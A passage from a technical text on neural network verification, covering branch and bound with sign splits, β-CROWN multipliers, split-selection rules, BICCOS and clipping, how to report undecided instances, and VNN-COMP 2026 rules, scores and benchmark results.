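When x1 ≥ 0, both pre-activations range over [−1, 2] and the upper line is ⅔(z + 1). Adding the two lines gives y ≤ (4/3)·x1 + 4/3, which reaches 8/3, still too high to prove the property "y is at most 2.5". Splitting the range of x2 in half as well lowers the bound to exactly 2.5, which proves the property but leaves no margin for rounding errors.

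Splitting on the sign of z1 seems useless at first. If z1 ≤ 0, then y = a2 ≤ 2. If z1 ≥ 0, then a1 = z1, but the second neuron still has bounds [−2, 2], and

y ≤ z1 + ½·z2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

which reaches 3 at (1, 1). Splitting this case on z2 removes the last triangle. The output is then 2·x1 if z2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 if z2 ≤ 0, and both are at most 2. Three cases prove the property and give the exact maximum.

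Splitting the input never brings the bound down to exactly 2. For any square of side w with a corner at (1, 1), z2 lies in [−w, w] and the triangle bound is 2 + w/2. Splitting into small enough squares can prove any threshold above 2, but the search would never finish on the property "y is at most 2", even though it is true.

Splitting on signs always terminates, because there are finitely many neurons and each needs at most one split along any path. Once every unstable neuron in a case has a fixed sign, the network is linear there, and a linear program finds its exact extreme value. If that value violates the property, the input that attains it is a real counterexample. Branch and bound is therefore complete, provided that the bounding method takes the sign constraints into account. But the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron, and the hardness results in the first section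 make it unlikely that any method can avoid this on every network.

The number of inputs largely determines which kind of split to use. One input split narrows the ranges of many neurons in every layer, while a sign split removes the relaxation of one neuron. Input splits therefore suit networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have five, so halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes. For an image with hundreds of pixels, the same procedure would give far too many boxes to check, so verifiers for image classifiers use sign splits.

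### Sign constraints in the backward pass

A linear program can include the constraint z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, but the ordinary backward pass can't, because its last step optimises over the whole input box, including inputs that don't belong to the case. When both neurons of the small network are active, y = 2·x1, and the ordinary pass gives a lower bound of −2 from x1 = −1. The constraints exclude that value, since no input with x1 = −1 makes both neurons active.

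β-CROWN gives each sign constraint a nonnegative multiplier β. In this case z1 and z2 can't be negative, so subtracting multiples of them can only lower the expression:

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

Setting β1 = β2 = 0 gives the ordinary bound of −2. Setting both to ½ gives x1, which is at least −1, and setting both to 1 gives 0, the exact minimum. For a neuron fixed as inactive, the term has the opposite sign. In a deeper network, the backward pass adds the term when it reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues as before.

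Every choice of nonnegative multipliers gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize the multipliers and slopes together with a few gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that with fixed hidden bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same value as the linear program with sign constraints. The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible cases. Suppose a case requires z ≥ 0 and z′ ≥ 0, but z + z′ is at most −0.5 on the whole input region. Giving both constraints the multiplier β raises the lower bound by at least 0.5·β, so the bound grows without limit as β increases and the verifier can discard the case. CROWN without these multipliers can't detect this contradiction, so it is incomplete even if it splits every neuron.

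In practice, β-CROWN examines many more cases per second. On the CIFAR10 network called Base, a verifier based on linear programs examined an average of 1,021 cases in 2,368 seconds, or one every 2.3 seconds. With the same rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 in 226 seconds, or roughly 2,250 per second. Part of the difference is due to β-CROWN running on a GPU.

### Which neuron to split

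Each split can double the remaining work, so the order matters. BaBSR, a widely used rule, uses quantities already available to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to pick a few candidates, computes bounds for the cases each would produce, and chooses the best split. On Base, switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced β-CROWN's average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and halved the time.

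Looking one step ahead doesn't always help in choosing a split. On the small network, either sign split leaves the bound for the worse of its two cases at 3. A rule that scores a split by its worse case would therefore score either one as no improvement, even though two such splits complete the proof.

Li and colleagues, in their paper of March 2026, use the failed proof itself. Their score for a neuron is its term |c_i|·e_i at the relaxation's worst point, but only where the backward pass used an upper line, because slope optimisation can already reduce the errors of lower lines. Counting both kinds of error made the search much longer. On Base, the average rose from 578 branches to 43,855 on the instances that both versions solved. They tested the rule inside α,β-CROWN, with these mean results per instance:

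| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues' rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR10, Wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s |
| CIFAR10, Base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 911 branches, 8.5 s | 996 branches, 9.6 s | 651 branches, 8.4 s |

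The reduction from 1,699 branches to 8 comes mostly from a few hard instances, which account for nearly all of BaBSR's average. Its median on that network was one branch. On Wide, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of instances but did worse on a few very hard ones, which raised its mean. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three, so it remains the safer default when the GPU has enough memory for the extra bounds.

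### Reusing the cases already proved

Ordinary branch and bound makes no further use of a case once it has a proof. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn each proved case into a constraint for the rest of the search, and call the method BICCOS. Let δ_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any violation must have at least one of them active:

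δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

In general, if the proved case fixes the neurons in a set P as active and those in a set N as inactive, the constraint is

(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The relaxation allows each δ to take any value between 0 and 1, so the constraint can tighten the bound even in cases that have split none of these neurons. Unlike the joint constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 2, it excludes inputs that the network really accepts, but only inputs for which the property already has a proof. It is therefore valid for one property only.

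A constraint with fewer neurons excludes more cases, so BICCOS tries to drop neurons from each proved case. In the small network, the case z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 has the bound 2 and gives δ1 ≤ δ2. The bound is still 2 without the condition on z1, so BICCOS gets the stronger constraint δ2 = 1, which means the second neuron must be active in any violation. BICCOS also builds several shallow search trees before the main search. A tree that splits on z1 first proves the case z1 ≤ 0 and gives δ1 = 1. Together, the two constraints leave only the case y = 2·x1, where y is at most 2.

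On a large network, the mixed-integer solver that GCP-CROWN relies on may not return any cutting planes before the time limit. BICCOS instead gets its constraints from bounds that the search computes anyway. Zhou and colleagues also had to extend GCP-CROWN's bound propagation, because a later split can turn some of the δ's in a constraint into constants. With the extension, all cases can share one list of constraints.

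### Shrinking the region between splits

Most branch-and-bound verifiers compute the hidden layers' bounds only once, at the start, even though each split shrinks the relevant region. Clip-and-Verify updates these bounds with little computation, using linear constraints on the inputs that come either from sign splits or from the requirement that the output violate the property.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. On the small network, it reduces the box to x1 ≥ 0.5 and proves that y is at most 2.5 without splitting, by the same argument as Ehlers' procedure. Ehlers used linear programs to shrink the box, but for a single constraint, a closed formula gives each new side. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons on the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds per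 case, compared with up to 10 seconds for new backward passes.

Complete clipping bounds a neuron directly under the constraint. Suppose a hidden neuron computes 2·x1 + x2 and the case requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Each input can still reach −1, so relaxed clipping leaves the box unchanged and the lower bound at −3. With a multiplier β ≥ 0,

2·x1 + x2 ≥ (2 − β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2 ≥ −|2 − β| − |1 − β|.

This function of β is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, where a coefficient changes sign. The best value must be at one of these points, and β = 1 gives the exact minimum, −1. For n inputs, sorting the points finds the best multiplier in about n log n steps. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the paper's comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds to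 reach similar accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. For networks with few inputs, where the verifier splits on inputs, they compared α,β-CROWN with and without complete clipping:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Total time | Instances verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s to 84 s | 40 to 40 |
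| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s to 169 s | 138 to 139 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s to 2,846 s | 194 to 194 |

The number of cases fell by 96%, 79% and 52% on the three benchmarks. The time fell much less on the first two, and on the third it almost doubled because each case took longer. On the third benchmark, relaxed clipping, combined with a step that clips the two halves after a split instead of the region before it, removed fewer cases but reduced the time to 1,166 seconds.

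The savings matter more on problems that otherwise don't finish. On a stability property for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish within the three-day limit without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger region of the same system, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and 1.5 billion cases.

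The table gives the number of instances verified for image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons. The last column gives the maximum number of instances that any verifier could verify.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR10, residual | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
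| CIFAR100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

β-CROWN left 92 instances undecided below the upper limit. BICCOS proved 13 more than β-CROWN, clipping 17 more, and the combination 32 more, so the two methods mostly help on different instances. BICCOS gained the most on oval22, while clipping did more on the CIFAR100 networks. On a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, clipping halved the average time and reduced the number of cases by nearly 45%, but certified accuracy rose only from 59% to 61%.

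## Time limits and the results left unknown

Branch and bound decides every instance if it can run until no cases are open. In practice it runs under a time limit, and a complete verifier that still has open cases when the limit expires returns "unknown", as an incomplete one can.

### What a stopped search leaves behind

Suppose a verifier tries to prove "y is at most 2.5" on the small network by splitting the inputs, and it runs out of time after the first split. It has proved the case x1 ≤ 0, where the bound is 4/3. The case x1 ≥ 0 has a bound of 8/3 and is still open, though one more split would have finished the proof. The answer is "unknown", but recording only that would omit what the search established, which is that the property holds on half of the input square and that y is at most 8/3 on all of it.

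The number of closed cases is a poor measure of progress because a single open case can need more splits than all the others together. If every case splits in two and none closes early, a time limit ten times as long allows only about three more splits along each path, since three splits multiply the number of cases by 8 and four multiply it by 16. A longer limit therefore helps mainly with instances that were nearly finished. For the others, tightening the bounds is usually a better use of effort.

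### Reasons for having no answer

A time limit is only one reason why a verifier may fail to decide an instance.

| Result | What happened | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Cases were still open when time ran out | More time, a faster machine, tighter bounds |
| Early "unknown" | The method finished, but its bound was too loose | A tighter method, or splitting |
| Out of memory | The computation didn't fit on the machine | Smaller batches, more memory, dividing the network |
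| Unsupported operation | The tool couldn't process part of the network | Another tool, or an equivalent network |

Counting all of these results as timeouts wrongly implies that a longer time limit could resolve them all. The linear program's bound on the small network is 3 no matter how long the solver runs. An unsupported operation doesn't show that the property is hard to prove, because the tool never began the proof.

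In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the tools were correct on 11% of them, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on 86%. The tools don't fully support C's standard mathematics library, which neural network code uses for functions such as tanh. But supplying explicit implementations of these functions improved the results very little, so missing support was probably not the main obstacle.

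Memory can also limit the verification of large networks. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues divide verification into a sequence of smaller problems. The verifier shows that the outputs of one part of the network stay inside some set, then uses only that fact to analyse the next part. If the set is too loose, the method refines it. On 7 networks and 140 properties, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing verifiers.

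### Reporting the undecided share

As in the first section's example, undecided images leave a range for the robust share. If the verifier proves p of N images robust and leaves t undecided, then

p/N ≤ robust share ≤ (p + t)/N.

The lower end is the certified accuracy, and the upper end is the accuracy under attack, if every counterexample the verifier found counts as a successful attack.

Some papers leave undecided instances out of their statistics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check parts of networks, allows 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and computes its robustness statistics only from batches with a definite result. This means dividing p by N − t, which always gives a number inside the interval but assumes that undecided instances are robust as often as decided ones. There is no particular reason to expect that, since instances are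 left undecided because they are hard.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that 1% to 5% of instances timed out in its main experiments, so the assumption can't change the results much. In one set of variations, the average timeout rate on TaxiNet, a network for steering taxiing aircraft, was 8.6%. Readers can use these rates to calculate the interval that contains the robust share. For example, if 90% of the decided cases were robust and 8.6% of all cases were undecided, the robust share of all cases would lie between 82.3% and 90.9%.

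A much larger set of timeouts comes from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University. He trained six image classifiers to be certifiably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first three columns of figures below are from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The last column adds the undecided share to the certified accuracy.

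| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR10, wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR10, CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR10, wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, CNN-7, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
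| TinyImageNet, wide CNN-7, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

About 5% of the tasks (2,994 of 60,000) were undecided, and these used roughly 832 hours of computation.

Either the first network or its wide version could be the more robust. The first network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the upper end of the wide network's interval is two points higher. The intervals overlap for the other two pairs as well. At radius 8/255 the overlap is small. The wide network could be ahead only if at least 90 of its 132 undecided images were robust, and even then only if hardly any of the other network's 134 were. At 2/255 it is very uncertain which network is more robust, and a table of certified accuracies alone would not show this.

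The interval applies only to the images tested. For a share near 66%, the 95% sampling margin is about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 images but 6.6 with 200, so an estimate from a small test can be imprecise even if the verifier decides every instance.

### The rules of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the broadest available comparison of verifiers under time limits. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted for. The extended track had 245 instances across six benchmarks. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks and ranked seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

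Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the rules cap their total at six hours per benchmark. In 2026 the average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to one hour for a benchmark of six instances from Collins Aerospace in the extended track. The longest average in the regular track was 20 minutes, for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some ACAS Xu instances originally took days, but in 2026 three tools decided all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each.

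The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chose a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, 32 virtual CPUs and a 24 GB GPU, or 8 virtual CPUs and a 16 GB GPU. The organisers measured how long each tool took to start and adjusted its time limits accordingly.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool on it scores 100, and a tool with a negative total scores 0. Speed earns no extra points. On the first ACAS Xu instance, PyRAT took about 2 seconds and NNV 98, and both received 10 points.

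These are the regular-track results for the first four tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

| Tool | Score | Decided | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
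| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN left 208 instances undecided, and 190 of them came from just five benchmarks, all on the robustness of image classifiers. The largest group was 77 instances on vision transformers.

Vibecheck came second, as it did in the extended track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding system, and call it "vibe-coded". It combines zonotopes, star sets, slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming with branch and bound on a GPU. It is remarkable that a largely machine-written verifier got so close to one built over many years. Vibecheck received no penalties, which is good evidence that its answers are reliable but doesn't prove soundness, because the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

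### What the scoring rewards

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. A tool that answers "proved" with probability q of being right gains on average if

10q − 150(1 − q) > 0,

which means q > 93.75%. The rules therefore discourage careless answers but still reward a confident guess.

SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and returns "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On LinearizeNN, a set of 60 instances about an aircraft taxiing controller, SobolBox answered every instance correctly and tied for first place with eight other tools. On cGAN, which concerns image generators, it gave 19 correct answers and two wrong ones. Its total there was −110 points, which counted as a score of 0.

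The penalty for a wrong answer can outweigh several extra correct ones. On SoundnessBench, where some instances have deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, for 440 points. Vibecheck won with 530 points by giving 53 correct answers and no wrong ones. NeuralSAT decided 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances correctly, but its 86 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to 0.

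Weighting benchmarks equally stops the largest ones from dominating, but it gives instances different weights in different benchmarks. On traffic sign recognition, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. This 14-instance difference was worth 38.9 points, more than half of the final gap between the two tools. On safeNLP, 14 instances would have been worth 1.3 points. The scores are therefore best read together with the counts.

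### How far an attack and simple bounds go

SuperSimple, also by Kaulen, is a baseline that runs without a licence. It runs a projected gradient attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It never splits a problem into cases, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what splitting and the other refinements add.

The raw totals exaggerate the difference because SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues count 17 for SuperSimple and 24 for α,β-CROWN, and SuperSimple appears in 16 of the regular track's result tables. On those 16 benchmarks, with 2,815 instances in all, the counts are:

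| | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,607 | 1,087 |

SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 34% as many proofs. More than half of its decided instances come from safeNLP, where its attack found all 662 known counterexamples. The results vary widely by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple proofs | α,β-CROWN proofs | SuperSimple counterexamples | α,β-CROWN counterexamples |
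|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers (malbeware) | 150 | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| Image classifiers, short limits (cora) | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Sheared digits (dist_shift) | 72 | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| Power grids (ml4acopf) | 69 | 17 | 62 | 0 | 6 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 194 | 26 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
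| CIFAR100 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

Incomplete bounds are almost enough for the malware classifiers, where SuperSimple missed only one instance. On cora, it came within five instances of the winner, although most of the decided instances there are counterexamples. Kaulen points out that a benchmark that such a simple tool nearly solves is of little use for measuring further progress.

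On ACAS Xu, where input splitting works well, a tool that doesn't split misses most of the available proofs.

SuperSimple's zeros are harder to interpret. It ran on the machine without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN had one. On large networks, SuperSimple may have run out of time before it finished computing its bounds, or the bounds may have been too loose, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

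### How the choice of instances affects the results

Some of those zeros also result from how the α,β-CROWN team built the benchmarks. For CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, the team removed the images that plain CROWN can verify, which are the ones SuperSimple would have found easiest. Removing them makes sense for a competition, because easy instances don't distinguish between strong tools, but it means the percentages are not certified accuracies.

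Suppose CROWN proves 400 of 1,000 images robust, an attack breaks 200, and the benchmark keeps the other 400. A verifier that proves 240 of those scores 60% on the benchmark but certifies 64% of the original images, counting the 400 that CROWN proved. CROWN alone scores 0% on the benchmark but certifies 40% of the originals.

The ml4acopf benchmark uses settings chosen to make a simple projected gradient attack fail, and SoundnessBench hides counterexamples from the same kind of attack. These two benchmarks account for 51 of the 80 counterexamples by which SuperSimple trailed the winner, so the totals may understate how well SuperSimple's attack does on ordinary problems.

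The vision transformer benchmark leaves out both kinds of easy instance. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN came next with 123. No tool found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" without computing anything would have scored the same as ACT. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its ten wrong answers on other benchmarks are a reason for caution.

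The Challenging Certified Training benchmark oversamples hard cases. For each of the six classifiers in the earlier table, Kaulen took two images that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original tasks. In the competition, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 instances (63%), with an average time limit of six minutes per instance. This rate is a poor estimate of how often it would decide a random test image, since it decided 95% of them in the original run.

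Participants also influence the competition by proposing benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including one with outside collaborators. Vibecheck won two of these seven, but a team naturally proposes problems on which its own methods are useful.

### Tuned tools and default settings

Developers see the competition's benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. In 2025 they had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test sets, so they could tune to a type of network but not to individual instances. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and recommends the main version for all other purposes. The NNV team chooses a different approach for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, so its results may be closer to what a new user would get. Ladner and colleagues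 list less tuning as an idea for future competitions.

König ran verifiers with their default settings, as a practitioner probably would, and found that the strongest ones often succeed on different instances. On 2,500 robustness instances for MNIST networks with ReLUs, at least one of three GPU verifiers decided 2,308, but all three decided only 948. On each of the other 1,360 decided instances, a user who chose the wrong verifier would have got "unknown". König found the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN performed similarly on fully connected networks but each solved many instances that the other did not. If a verifier leaves an instance undecided, running a second one that works differently may therefore be a better use of time than running the first one longer.

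## Which networks are within reach: size, architecture and training

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that verifiers have handled networks with up to a million neurons. Yet in the 2026 competition, the winning verifier left more than a third of the instances undecided on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The table, with figures from Ladner and colleagues, shows that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether a network can be verified.

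| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Decided by α,β-CROWN | Decided by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
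| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Quadrotor stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because VGG-16 instances had 20 minutes each, vision transformer instances had 100 seconds, and the transformer benchmark excluded easy cases. But PyRAT failed on 72 of 80 instances for the smallest network in the table, while it verified most properties of a network 500,000 times as large.

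### What makes a network hard to verify

About 103 million of VGG-16's parameters belong to a single fully connected layer near the end. Its first layer has only about 1,700 filter weights but 3.2 million neurons, because it applies each filter at every position. If one pixel changes, the 3 × 3 filters carry the change to at most 9 positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 neurons, and then to at most 1,600 neurons in the second layer. The other neurons in these layers stay constant and need no relaxation. When every input varies, the verifier depends instead on a small radius to keep most neurons stable.

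The small network shows the effect of the radius. Suppose the region is a square around the input (0.6, 0.1), so that z1 is centred on 0.7 and z2 on 0.5.

| Radius | Unstable neurons | True maximum of y | Linear upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 0.30 | z2 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 0.40 | z1 and z2 | 2.00 | 2.15 |

Up to a radius of 0.25 the network is linear on the region, and even a network with millions of neurons would be easy to verify under that condition. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021), which studies how fast a network's output can change, found that the choice between boxes and zonotopes in the forward pass mattered less at larger radii, probably because so many ReLUs were unstable that zonotopes lost their advantage.

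Global robustness concerns all admissible inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one, and the verifier has to compare two runs of the network at once. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), local tools scale to thousands of neurons, while existing verifiers for a form of global robustness restricted to inputs the network classifies with high confidence handle only tens. The quadrotor benchmark is hard for a similar reason, because its region, a ring around the point where the aircraft should settle, covers many quite different states.

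The competition's Relusplitter benchmark separates the function from the way a network computes it. It takes an existing network and property and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if z ranges over [1, 3], its ReLU is stable and passes z through exactly. The network could instead compute

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both ReLUs are now unstable, and at z = 2 the triangle relaxation allows each to output anything from 0 to 0.5. The relaxed value of z can therefore be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 120 instances and proved 96 of them, while SuperSimple, which doesn't split cases, proved only 28.

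Depth matters because each layer's bounds are computed from the already loose bounds of the layer before. In a network with layers of 1,024 neurons and random weights of standard deviation 1/√1,024, the absolute weights into a neuron add up to about 25.5, so interval analysis widens a box by that factor in each affine layer. A ReLU on an interval centred at zero then halves the width. Over five layers the box grows about 340,000-fold, while a typical random perturbation doesn't grow at all.

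The last factor is the choice of nonlinear functions. The traffic sign classifiers use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Even bounds of [−0.001, 0.001] on its input allow both outputs, so reducing the radius doesn't gradually reduce the error the way it does for ReLU. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for these classifiers, but this is only weak evidence that they are hard to verify, since α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties.

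### How the computation grows

The next table shows roughly how time and memory grow for a fully connected network with n inputs and m layers of n neurons, most of them unstable. The figures leave out constant factors and the memory for the weights. The last two columns use m = 10 and n = 1,000.

| Method | Time | Memory | Example: operations | Example: stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | mn² | n | 10⁷ | 10³ |
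| Zonotopes | m²n³ | mn² | 10¹¹ | 10⁷ |
| Backward linear bounds, all neurons | m²n³ | n² | 10¹¹ | 10⁶ |
| One linear program | up to m³n³ per solver step | up to m²n² | 10¹² per step | 10⁸ |
| Semidefinite program, interior-point solver | m⁶n⁶ | m⁴n⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Semidefinite program, first-order solver | mn² per step | mn | 10⁷ per step | 10⁴ |

The running times of zonotopes and backward bounds grow at the same rate, because zonotopes accumulate noise symbols and backward bounds need a separate pass for every neuron. Tightening all the hidden bounds by linear programming would take up to 20,000 linear programs in the example. Convolutional layers reduce most of these figures because their matrices are mostly zeros. Branch and bound multiplies the figures by the number of cases.

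The first-order semidefinite solver has modest requirements per step but may need thousands of steps. According to a review by the research institute appliedAI, it can handle networks of up to about 20,000 neurons and 2 million parameters, roughly ten times the size that interior-point solvers can.

More hardware eases memory limits. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies two techniques from large language model training to verification. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix operations among several GPUs, and sharding stores only part of the parameters on each. Neither technique tightens the relaxation, so the bounds for a network that fits in memory may still be too loose to be useful.

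### Training for small bounds

Developers can make verification easier by changing the network's weights during training. Ordinary training minimises a loss on each example. For a classifier with margins m_j, the usual cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)),

where the sum runs over all wrong classes. It is small when every margin is large. Robust training would use the smallest margins in the whole region, but computing them exactly is as hard as verification.

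Adversarial training computes the loss from the margins at an input that an attack found. The attack may miss the worst input, so this loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training in its original form computes the loss from lower bounds on the margins, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With interval bounds, this is the interval bound propagation (IBP) loss. Developers usually start with a perturbation radius of zero and increase it gradually, because the intervals of an untrained network are far too wide to be informative.

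CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, computes bounds on the hidden neurons with intervals and then makes one backward pass from the margins, avoiding a separate backward pass for each hidden neuron. In the standard schedule, training gradually shifts from the backward bound to the plain interval bound.

SABR (Müller et al., 2023) first runs an attack, then propagates a small box around the point the attack finds. MTL-IBP (De Palma et al., 2024) weights the adversarial loss by 1 − α and the IBP loss by α, and adds them. Both methods are designed to give a training loss between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

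Suppose training should keep the output of the small network low on the full input square, where its true maximum is 2. The methods would work with these estimates of that maximum. (MTL-IBP really mixes losses, but mixing outputs illustrates the idea.)

| Method | Estimate of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Attack | 2 |
| SABR, box of radius 0.1 | 2.2 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 2.2 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3 |
| IBP | 4 |

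These figures hold only if the attack succeeds. If it gets stuck at y = 0, the MTL-IBP estimate is only 0.4, well below the true maximum. An unsound estimate is acceptable during training because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the successful losses as "expressive", meaning that a parameter α moves the loss continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the bound-based loss at α = 1, and the loss never decreases as α increases. Developers can then use only as much of the interval bound as later verification needs. Small values of α favour ordinary accuracy and leave more work to branch and bound.

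### Why looser bounds train better networks

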